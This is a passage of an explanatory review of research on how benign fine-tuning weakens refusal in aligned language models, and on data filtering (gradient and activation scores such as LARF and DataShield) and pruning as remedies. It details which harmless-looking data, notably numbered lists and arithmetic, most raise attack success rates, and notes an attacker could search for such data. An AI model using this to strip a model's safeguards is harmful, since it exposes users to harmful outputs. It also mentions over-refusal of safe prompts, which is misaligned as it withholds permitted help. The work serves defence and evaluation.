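# Removing harmless-looking training data that weakens AI safety, and pruning models to keep them safe

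## How fine-tuning and pruning change a model that refuses

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. They first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for working malware. Researchers call the result an aligned model.

Companies and researchers often fine-tune a model that refuses harmful requests, training it a little further on a smaller dataset of their own so that it does their particular job better. If the new data pair harmful requests with helpful answers, the model predictably learns to comply with harmful requests. It is less clear why refusal also weakens when the data contain no such examples. Fine-tuning on a few thousand recipes, summaries and trivia questions can leave a model answering requests that it used to refuse.

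### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran the first systematic tests in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two leading models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on two public datasets that most later experiments reuse: Alpaca, some 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly, some 15,000 records written by employees of the software company Databricks. Before fine-tuning, they removed all safety-related examples (1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly), so the data contained no examples that could reinforce refusal.

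To test the models, the researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories taken from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate below is the share of answers that scored 5, before and after one epoch (one pass through the dataset) of fine-tuning.

| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
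| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The "before" figures differ between datasets because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. Deliberate sabotage does far more damage. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples took the same two models to 91.8% and 80.0%. But people who fine-tune on benign data aren't trying to break anything, so they have little reason to check for damage.

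Training settings strongly affect how harmful a fine-tuned model becomes. Llama-2's 16.1% harmfulness rate on Alpaca comes from the officially recommended settings. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size (the number of examples behind each step) from 128 to 16, the same data produced a rate of 46.4%. With more epochs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell, from 31.8% after one to 23.0% after five, probably because an overfitted model gets worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. So a drop in harmfulness after an intervention might only reflect milder training settings or a less capable model.

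The loss was also greater for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories, in both models and on every benign dataset. Qi and colleagues guessed that the original safety training included little about these topics, or that the pretraining text covered topics unevenly, but they did not investigate further.

Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data restores only part of the lost safety. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 500 safety examples reduced it to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%.

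Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting, or a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists newer explanations, including that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer and that refusal depends on a small share of the weights. The problem persists in newer research. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report models going from almost no harmful answers to as many as 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. Qi and colleagues also warned that an attacker could search for the most harmful benign data, which fits an idea behind much of the later work, that a few examples cause most of the damage.

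### What a training step changes

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to compute, from the text it is given, a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-2-7b-Chat has about seven billion weights.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the responses it ought to give. The loss on each example is −log p(response | prompt), so it is higher when the model assigns the response a lower probability. This loss is the sum of the losses on the response's tokens. A token to which the model assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch.

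When a model is fine-tuned on a recipe, the loss has no term for how the model handles a question about bombs. A step that makes the recipe more probable can therefore disturb weights that refusals depend on, and nothing in the loss corrects this. Whether a step does so depends partly on its direction. Two examples with similar gradients push the weights in similar ways, even if their texts have nothing obvious in common.

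Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, uses fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them (*LoRA*, 2021). Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 addition requires training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Even the small change LoRA makes to a model can weaken its refusals. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama-2's harmfulness rate after training on Alpaca was 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning. This doesn't show that LoRA is more dangerous, because the LoRA run used a batch size of 16 and a higher learning rate. Full fine-tuning with a batch size of 16 gave 23.6%, which closes most of the gap.

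Some methods use hidden states instead of gradients. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (often thousands) that represents the text so far. Requests that the model treats alike tend to have similar hidden states, so researchers can compare examples without training on them.

### Counting refusals

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so a lower rate is safer. The rate depends more than it should on which requests are used and on who or what scores the responses.

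Four sets of harmful requests recur in this research. AdvBench has 520 blunt commands to do something harmful. HEx-PHI is the later name for Qi and colleagues' 330 requests. *HarmBench* (2024) is a standard benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, and it includes a classifier trained to score the answers. DirectHarm4 has 400 direct requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models most often fail to refuse.

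Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, built DirectHarm4 because AdvBench missed failures that they could find by hand. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on grade-school maths problems. Its attack success rate (ASR) barely moved on AdvBench, from 0.19% to 0.26%, but rose from 2.75% to 11.00% on DirectHarm4. With a different prompt template (the fixed text around the user's request), ASR rose from zero to 4.55% on AdvBench and from 4.75% to 46.42% on DirectHarm4. A low ASR on AdvBench alone is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model still refuses.

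Researchers score attacks in two main ways. Keyword matching searches the answer for phrases like "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Alternatively, a judge model reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. Qi and colleagues used both methods on the same outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned for one epoch on Alpaca, and got an attack success rate of 44.55% with keyword matching and 31.8% with GPT-4 as the judge. Keyword matching can mistake harmless answers for successful attacks and harmful answers for refusals. One model, asked to promote a "secret" betting system, wrote a post about gambling responsibly, which counted as a successful attack because it contained no refusal phrase. Another gave real advice on smuggling, but its answer counted as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal".

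Judges agree better with people, but they still disagree with each other. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic scorers on the same 1,040 answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3. One of the researchers labelled the answers by hand and found attack success rates (ASRs) of 4.2% and 5.0%. The scorers' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker. The scorers differ partly because some measure whether the model did as it was told, and others measure whether the answer could hurt anyone. The cutoff also affects the result. On one judge's 1-to-5 scale, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues do, gave 1.3%. Comparing ASRs between papers that scored them differently therefore makes little sense.

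Fine-tuning can also make a model's safety harder to measure, because it can damage the model's ability to write coherently. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice science questions. Some then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, flagged many of those letters as unsafe. Even when the answers stayed coherent, the safety result could depend on the benchmark. After training on maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

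### Pruning and importance scores

Pruning means setting some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller or faster. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights regardless of position. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, or follows a fixed pattern, such as keeping at most two of every four neighbouring weights, which some Nvidia chips can use to run faster. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero.

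The simplest rule removes the smallest weights, and on large language models it works badly. A few features in their hidden states are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a tiny weight attached to one of them can matter more than a big weight attached to something faint. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, dealt with this by bringing the inputs into the score. Their method, Wanda, runs some sample texts through the model and gives each weight the importance score

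score = |weight| × ‖input‖,

where ‖input‖ is the norm of the values that reach that weight: square them, add them up over all the sample tokens, take the square root.

Take one neuron with four weights and a sample text of two tokens.

| Weight | Input, token 1 | Input, token 2 | Norm | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.0 |
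| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |

At 50% sparsity, pruning by size alone drops the weights 0.1 and −0.3. Wanda keeps the 0.1, which has the highest score, and drops the 0.9 instead. On the first token, the full neuron outputs 0.54 + 1.20 + 0.60 − 0.18 = 2.16. It outputs 1.80 after pruning with Wanda and 1.14 after pruning by size.

Wanda makes this comparison separately for each output of a layer, so every neuron loses the same share of its incoming weights. It doesn't change the remaining weights. When Wanda used 128 sample texts to remove half the weights of the original LLaMA-7B, the model's average accuracy on seven general tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. Pruning by size lowered it to 46.9%. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell only from 67.1% to 67.0% with Wanda. These tests measure general ability, so they don't show how pruning affects refusal.

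*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a gradient-based score alongside Wanda. This kind of score multiplies each weight by its gradient and takes the absolute value, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. It takes more computation than Wanda, but it measures the effect on the model's final answer, while Wanda's score covers only the output of a single layer.

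Whichever way the score is computed, it measures how important a weight is for the sample texts. If those texts are refusals instead of encyclopedia articles, the high scores mark the weights that matter for refusing, which makes a compression technique usable for safety.

### Two remedies, and what would count as success

One remedy is to score each fine-tuning example by how much it seems likely to weaken refusal, remove the worst examples, and train on the rest. The other is to prune the model by choosing weights based on their importance scores and setting them to zero. Pruning involves no further training and can be applied to the aligned model or to one that fine-tuning has already weakened.

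Both data removal and pruning have to keep refusal close to the original model's level, and on more than AdvBench. Data removal should be compared with removing the same number of examples at random, since a smaller dataset can also mean fewer training steps. For pruning, somebody has to read the answers, because a badly pruned model may produce gibberish, which keyword matching counts as compliance and a sensible judge counts as harmless.

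The model must also still do the job it was fine-tuned for, and safety methods can make it much worse at that job while making it only slightly safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which edits LoRA's additions after training to protect refusals. Its safest version lowered a Llama model's score on science questions from 74.1% to 67.7% and its rate of harmful answers from 3.6% to 3.3%.

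The model also must not start refusing harmless requests, a failure known as over-refusal. A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR alone can't detect this failure. The XSTest benchmark tests for it with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. After a successful remedy, the model should answer these prompts about as often as before.

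## Finding damaging examples in Alpaca and Dolly by gradient similarity

Reading a fine-tuning dataset doesn't help much in finding its most damaging examples when none of them look harmful. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) developed two ways to find safety-degrading examples, which are benign examples that make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests after training on them. Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is now more than three years old. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) still used the paper's gradient score as a baseline when removing a fifth of a dataset of almost a million examples.

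He and colleagues used keyword searches to remove harmful requests and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They then compared every remaining example with a small set of reference examples. For the harmful reference, they took ten requests about illegal activities, with compliant answers, from the 100 that Qi and colleagues had used for deliberate sabotage. For the safe reference, they paired the same ten requests with refusals from an aligned model.

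### Matching by hidden state

The method that needs less computation only requires running the model on each request and its answer. He and colleagues took the final-layer hidden state of the answer's last token for each benign example and each harmful reference example. They then chose the benign examples whose hidden states had the highest cosine similarity to the harmful ones. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

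This method assumes that examples with similar hidden states also change the weights in similar ways. That is plausible but can fail, because a hidden state represents a text and doesn't directly measure the effect of training on it.

### Deriving the gradient score

The second method estimates the effect of training. Write θ for the model's weights, ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on an example z, and ∇ℓ(z; θ) for the gradient of that loss. Suppose the model takes one training step on a benign example z, with learning rate η. Its new weights are

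θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ).

Now take a harmful reference example z′, which is a harmful request with a compliant answer. To estimate how the step on z changes the loss on z′, He and colleagues used a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope near the current weights:

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ).

The first equation gives θ′ − θ = −η ∇ℓ(z; θ). Substituting that and rearranging gives

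ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ).

The left side is how far the loss on the compliant answer falls, and a lower loss means the model gives that answer a higher probability. So training on the benign example should make this harmful answer more likely if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced this estimate in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to trace a model's predictions back to the training examples behind them. They added up the dot products over several copies of the model saved at different points in training. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to choose training data that would improve a particular skill. They also corrected it for Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the step for each weight.

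He and colleagues simplified this by computing the gradients only once, at the aligned model's starting weights, so the estimate is most accurate for the first training step and gets worse as the weights change. The original method has a milder version of this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

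Two adjustments made the score usable. One was to normalise the gradients, dividing each by its own length so that only its direction counts. Without this, short answers tend to get the highest scores. Xia and colleagues had found the same problem and traced it to how an answer's gradient is calculated, as the average of its tokens' gradients. These point in different directions and partly cancel out, so longer answers have smaller gradients.

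The other adjustment was to compute the loss on only the first ten tokens of each answer. The opening words usually determine whether a model is refusing, and He and colleagues found that gradients from those words were more informative. When they used only five tokens, the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples did less damage, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 44.8%, compared with 54.8% for ten tokens.

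### Subtracting the similarity to refusals

The simplest way to use these gradients is a one-sided score, which measures only how similar an example's gradient is to the harmful reference. He and colleagues found that they also had to account for refusals. They averaged the gradients of the harmful reference examples into one vector, g_harm, and those of the safe reference examples into another, g_safe. Writing g(z) for the gradient of a benign example and ⟨ , ⟩ for the dot product, the two-sided score is

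score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩.

The subtraction makes sense because a model can either comply with a harmful request or refuse it, so its safety depends on how likely compliance is relative to refusal. The loss is −log p, so for raw gradients, η times the score estimates the change in log(p(compliant answer) / p(refusal)). Normalising the gradients loses the scale of that change, but the score can still rank examples.

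The difference between the scores is easiest to see with gradients that have only two entries. Let g_harm = (1, 0) and g_safe = (0, 1), and take three benign examples whose gradients all have length 1.

| Example | Gradient | Similarity to harmful answers (one-sided score) | Similarity to refusals | Two-sided score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
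| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Example A ranks above B on the one-sided score, but training on A makes both harmful answers and refusals more likely, so the balance between them barely changes. B is far ahead on the two-sided score because training on it makes harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. C looks the safest on the one-sided score because training on it makes harmful answers less likely. But it reduces the likelihood of refusals even more, so it shifts the balance towards compliance exactly as much as A does.

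### Training on 100 chosen examples

To test both methods, He and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples for five epochs in batches of 20, a total of only 25 training steps per run. They then gave the model the 520 AdvBench requests and had GPT-3.5 score the answers from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a successful attack. The table gives the average ASR over five runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

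| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 chosen by hidden state | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| 100 chosen by two-sided gradient score | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Full dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

The original model's ASR was 0%, and training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%. Training on 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples did about as much damage. It also did more damage than training on all of Alpaca, although that comparison is less fair because the full-dataset runs used one epoch and batches of 128.

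The ranking also has to be accurate for low-scoring examples, since anyone filtering a dataset will train on those. The one-sided score failed badly on them.

| Dataset | Score | ASR, top 100 | ASR, bottom 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | One-sided | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Two-sided | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | One-sided | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Two-sided | 53.3% | 17.5% |

On Dolly, the one-sided ranking was nearly backwards. The examples least like the harmful reference did ten times as much damage as those most like it. He and colleagues suspected confounding factors but didn't identify them. Example C above shows one way this could happen. Another likely reason is that the harmful and safe references contain the same ten requests, so their gradients share a large component unrelated to complying or refusing. A benign example can get a high one-sided score by resembling this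 shared component, which cancels out in the two-sided score.

The two-sided score wasn't reliable on both datasets either. On Alpaca, the lowest-ranked examples were safer than random ones (3.8% against 13.0%). On Dolly, they appeared less safe (17.5% against 8.2%), but the standard deviation was 12 points, so the difference may be noise. Even the Alpaca result comes only from AdvBench, which has known blind spots.

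The results also depend heavily on which reference examples are used and how many. Ten were enough to find damaging data in these experiments, but when He and colleagues replaced the ten illegal-activity requests with ten involving hate speech, the ASR for the top 100 Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%. In another comparison, using five harmful reference examples instead of ten reduced the ASR from 54.8% to 17.1%.

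The examples that He and colleagues chose using Llama-2-7B-Chat also damaged other models. Training on the gradient-chosen Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 61.8% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 (28.8% with random examples), 43.3% for Llama-3-8B (25.9%) and 48.8% for Google's Gemma-7B (34.2%). The examples chosen by hidden state gave a higher ASR on all three, by 10 points on the larger Llama 2, 13.7 on Llama-3-8B and only half a point on Gemma. The gradient-chosen examples' advantage over random ones shrank from 53.5 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 14.6 on Gemma, so a ranking made with one model is only a rough guide for another.

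### Lists and arithmetic

The top-ranked examples look ordinary. They include requests for five ways to motivate yourself, an animal that can fly, and the sum of 2 and 6. But many involve lists or maths. The hidden-state method's top choices from Alpaca were all lists or bullet points. With the illegal-activity reference, 45 of the gradient method's top 100 were requests for a list, and with the hate-speech reference, 32 were maths or unit-conversion questions. In Dolly, about half of the top choices had answers that began as lists.

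He and colleagues checked whether these formats were damaging in themselves. They used keywords such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate" to collect list and maths examples from Alpaca, then trained on 100 random examples of each kind. The ASR was 39.4% for lists and 56.3% for maths, against 13.0% for random Alpaca examples. The maths result varied a lot with the questions used.

To test whether the list format does the damage or requests for lists differ in some other way, He and colleagues rewrote only the answers in 100 random examples as lists, sometimes just by putting "1." in front of an essay. The ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Because the requests were the same and the answers contained almost the same words, this is the study's clearest evidence that the list format causes the damage.

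The rewritten answers did even more damage than the genuine lists. This may be because many of the genuine lists have no numbers. In one example, the prompt asks for random words and the answer is a row of words separated by commas. If so, the damage comes less from listing things than from starting an answer with "1." That would fit one explanation He and colleagues offered, that refusal depends heavily on the first few words. A model that has learned to start with "1." does so where it would otherwise have said "I'm sorry, but". In the sample answers they published, the fine-tuned models responded to nearly every harmful request with a numbered list.

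The lists don't seem to be just an artefact of the gradient score, which uses only the first ten tokens and so picks up on how answers open. The hidden-state method uses the last token of the answer and found even more lists, and the rewriting experiment used neither score.

There is no comparable test for maths. He and colleagues reported that the gradients of lists and maths problems are more similar to harmful gradients than those of random examples are, with average cosine similarities of 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for maths problems and −0.04 for random examples. These differences are small and come from the same one-sided comparison that ranked the data badly. Reddy and colleagues' later filter also removed arithmetic word problems more often than problems with explicit algebra, but they presented this as a pattern, not a cause.

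### A first hint that removal could work

He and colleagues then applied the gradient method to GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths word problems, where they could measure task improvement as well as refusal. They trained the model on 100 examples at a time, then tested its maths on 500 GSM8K questions and its refusal of harmful requests on AdvBench.

| Training data | ASR | Maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
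| None | 0% | 18.4% |
| 100 random examples | 41.0% (17.5) | 21.0% (1.4) |
| 100 highest-ranked examples | 53.4% (4.0) | 21.0% (2.0) |
| 100 lowest-ranked examples | 19.4% (16.0) | 19.2% (1.7) |

Fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked examples instead of random ones roughly halved the attack success rate, with similar accuracy. This was the first sign that someone could filter out the damaging examples and still fine-tune the model for its task.

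This is weak evidence, though. With five runs for each condition and standard deviations of 16 and 17.5 points, the gap of 21.6 points is only about twice its standard error, so chance could plausibly account for a good part of it. The similar accuracy also doesn't show whether the safer examples teach maths as well as the others, because 100 examples taught the model so little. Random examples raised its accuracy by 2.6 points and the lowest-ranked ones by 0.8. And 19.4% is still far above the original model's 0%.

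The hidden-state method's ranking was backwards on GSM8K, where its top 100 examples gave an ASR of 18.3% and its bottom 100 gave 47.3%. He and colleagues concluded that gradients were more dependable, despite the extra computation. Other researchers have since returned to scoring examples by the model's internal activity, but with different scores. *DataShield* (2026), for example, measures how far each example shifts that activity towards compliance.

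He and colleagues trained only on small sets of selected examples and never tested removing such examples from a full dataset. Removing the 100 worst examples from Alpaca would leave about 50,000, including many other lists and arithmetic problems, and the experiments don't show how a model trained on the rest would behave. Their score is also less suited to training on a full dataset, because it predicts the effect of the first training step, and one pass through Alpaca in batches of 128 takes about 400 steps.

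A low score also doesn't guarantee safety under different training settings. In one comparison on Alpaca with a single epoch of training, reducing the batch size from 20 to 10 raised the ASR after training on the lowest-ranked examples from 7.3% to 23.5%. Guo and colleagues later found that newer models also lost much of their tendency to refuse after training on low-ranked examples, although they ranked the data by the one-sided similarity.

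### The same idea with spoken questions

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) extended the idea to models that take speech as input. In these models, an encoder turns sound into lists of numbers called embeddings, which a language model then processes. Roh and colleagues compared embeddings instead of gradients, so their method is closer to hidden-state matching.

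Their main dataset had 6,083 factual questions recorded by native speakers from 11 English accent regions. For each recording, they computed the cosine distance to the nearest harmful request, separately with encoders that capture the meaning of the words, the sound of the voice, or both. They then used LoRA to fine-tune three models on the closest quarter, half or three quarters of the recordings, leaving the encoders unchanged.

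Training on the quarter closest in meaning raised the ASR on a spoken version of AdvBench from 4.6% to 87.1% for Kimi-Audio, from 7.7% to 20.2% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.2% to 9.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the quarter chosen by the mixed encoder raised it further, to 30.1%. As with Alpaca, a person reading the data would have been unlikely to spot the problem. In one encoder's embeddings, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed was right next to a request for instructions on hacking a corporate network.

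The same questions could have opposite effects as text and as audio. When Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3 on the closest quarter, its ASR rose to 20.2% with the recordings but fell to 2.1% with their transcripts. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts did more damage than the recordings, with an ASR of 16.4% compared with 9.4%. Adding café noise to Kimi-Audio's training recordings cut its ASR from 87.1% to 1.0%, and adding traffic noise cut it to 18.5%. The noise didn't change the words, so closeness in meaning can't be the whole explanation.

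Part of the effect might come from how Roh and colleagues made the harmful recordings. They used a single text-to-speech program for all of them, so a benign recording could count as close to them simply because it sounded similar. All three models also use encoders from the Whisper family, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to models with other encoders.

Roh and colleagues also trained on the three quarters of recordings farthest from the harmful requests, which is the same as removing the closest quarter. This is closer to a test of removal than anything in the 2024 study. When they removed the quarter closest in meaning, Audio Flamingo 3 had an ASR of 2.3%, lower than before fine-tuning. When they removed the farthest quarter instead, the ASR was 32.1%, even though the two training sets were the same size and shared two thirds of their recordings.

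The other two models gave less consistent results. For Kimi-Audio, removing the closest quarter brought the ASR down to 0.8%, but training on only the farthest half raised it from 14.2% to 23.3% on a second set of harmful requests, SafetyBench. Qwen2.5-Omni got worse under almost every selection. Removing the quarter closest in meaning still left its ASR at 17.2% on SafetyBench, compared with 3.4% before fine-tuning. Roh and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on any data disturbs this model's refusals. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests worked much better. It brought the ASR down to 0.6% in the version that had reached 30.1% on AdvBench.

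## Filtering examples by the model's internal activations

When He and colleagues ranked examples using the model's hidden states, often called activations, the rankings were unreliable. Their method compared examples only with harmful answers, and only at the model's final layer. Two later methods, LARF and DataShield, also use hidden states, but they pick a layer in the middle of the model and take refusals into account as well as harmful answers.

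### Finding the layer that affects refusal most

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LARF in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*. They started with 110 borderline prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, as in "kill time". An aligned model wrongly refuses some of these, and a small change to its weights can push it toward either refusing or answering.

The researchers multiplied all the attention and feed-forward weights in one layer by 1.1, left the other layers alone and counted the refusals. They counted again with the layer's weights multiplied by 0.9, then repeated the test with 1.2 and 0.8. The sensitivity of layer *l* is

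k(l) = max over α of [refusals at (1 + α) − refusals at (1 − α)] / α, with α = 0.1 or 0.2.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 13 had the highest sensitivity, at 370. This means that, out of 110 prompts, strengthening the layer produced either 37 more refusals than weakening it (at 10% scaling) or 74 more (at 20%). Layer 13 was also the most sensitive in Llama 3.1, and layer 18 was the most sensitive in Qwen2.5-7B. Many layers behaved erratically when scaled by more than 20%.

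To check their choice of layer, Li and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples separately with each layer from 11 to 31 and fine-tuned Llama 3 on the top 1,000 from each ranking. The examples chosen with layer 13 weakened the model's safety the most.

The best layer may depend on the prompts, though. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same scaling test in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, using 36,000 requests in 18 languages. Across languages, the most sensitive layer was 9 in Llama 3 and 8 in Llama 3.1. LARF couldn't have found either layer because its search began at layer 11, on the assumption that earlier layers have little to do with safety.

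Once it has a layer, LARF needs reference examples. Li and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories, and paired each with a harmful answer and with a refusal. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each text and averaged the harmful ones into r_harm and the refusals into r_safe. A training example z with hidden state r(z) gets the score

score(z) = cos(r(z), r_harm) − cos(r(z), r_safe),

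where cos is cosine similarity. This is the same subtraction as in the two-sided gradient score, and it matters here too. When the researchers dropped the second term, the top-ranked examples did less damage and the bottom-ranked ones did much more.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who developed *DataShield*, first asked whether benign fine-tuning stops a model from recognising harmful requests, or whether the model still recognises them as well as before but answers them anyway.

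In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction is the average hidden state for harmless prompts minus the average for harmful ones, measured at the prompt's last token. The compliance direction is the average hidden state for compliant answers to harmful requests minus the average for refusals of the same requests. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the middle layers, so a hidden state can move far along one without moving much along the other.

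The researchers then ran the DirectHarm4 requests through the model before and after benign fine-tuning. The hidden states barely moved along the harmfulness direction but moved much further along the compliance direction. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters in a plot of the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but had become more compliant.

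That evidence comes from one model, and part of the argument depends on interpreting a plot. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden state, to detect harmful requests in eight aligned models. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on benign data.

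At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in all 138 models as in the originals, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation shrank a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the model starts its answer. In the 84 models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 points, the probes kept a median of 38% of the original separation at this position, compared with 87% in the other models. The activations for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, while those for harmless requests had stayed in place. The shift was largest for the requests that a model went on to answer.

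The DataShield finding seems to hold well beyond Llama 3, with two qualifications. First, the probes kept a median of 84% of their separation at the request itself in the weakened models when tested on requests from sources not used to train them, so some of the distinction may be lost. Second, a probe can show that a hidden state contains information about harm, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues did not claim that the drift causes the loss of refusal.

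### Scoring examples by their shift towards compliance

If benign fine-tuning makes a model more compliant, a natural way to find the worst examples is to measure how far each one pushes in that direction. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' deliberately harmful dataset, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. Writing h_l for the hidden state at layer *l*, averaged over the tokens of an answer, the compliance direction is

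v_l = mean of h_l over compliant answers − mean of h_l over refusals.

They chose the layer with a *compliance-aware score*, which needs no scaling tests:

CAS(l) = (vᵀBv) / (vᵀ(B + W)v).

Here v is the compliance direction at that layer, B measures how far apart the two groups' averages are, and W measures how much answers vary within each group. Multiplying by v on both sides reduces each answer to its position along that direction. The score is the share of the variation in these positions that comes from the difference between complying and refusing.

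Suppose two refusals have values of 0 and 2, and two compliant answers have values of 8 and 10. The variation is 64 between groups and 4 within groups, so the score is 64/68, or 0.94. If the refusals were at 0 and 8 and the compliant answers at 2 and 10, the score would be 4/68, or 0.06, and the layer would be nearly useless for telling the two groups apart.

The highest-scoring layers were 14 in both Llama models and 19 in Qwen2.5, each one layer higher than LARF's choice. These may be the same hidden states as LARF's, numbered differently, because Li and colleagues count layers from 0 and label the output of layer 13 as number 14.

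The last step is to score the training data. With v̂ for the compliance direction rescaled to length 1, the *compliance shift score* of an example is

CSS = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v̂.

An example scores highly if its answer is much further along the compliance direction than the answer the model would have given. As a made-up example, if hidden states had only two entries and v = (3, 4), then v̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

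| Training example | Model's own answer | Training answer | Position, own answer | Position, training answer | CSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainstorming | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Essay | (3, 4) | (4, 4) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
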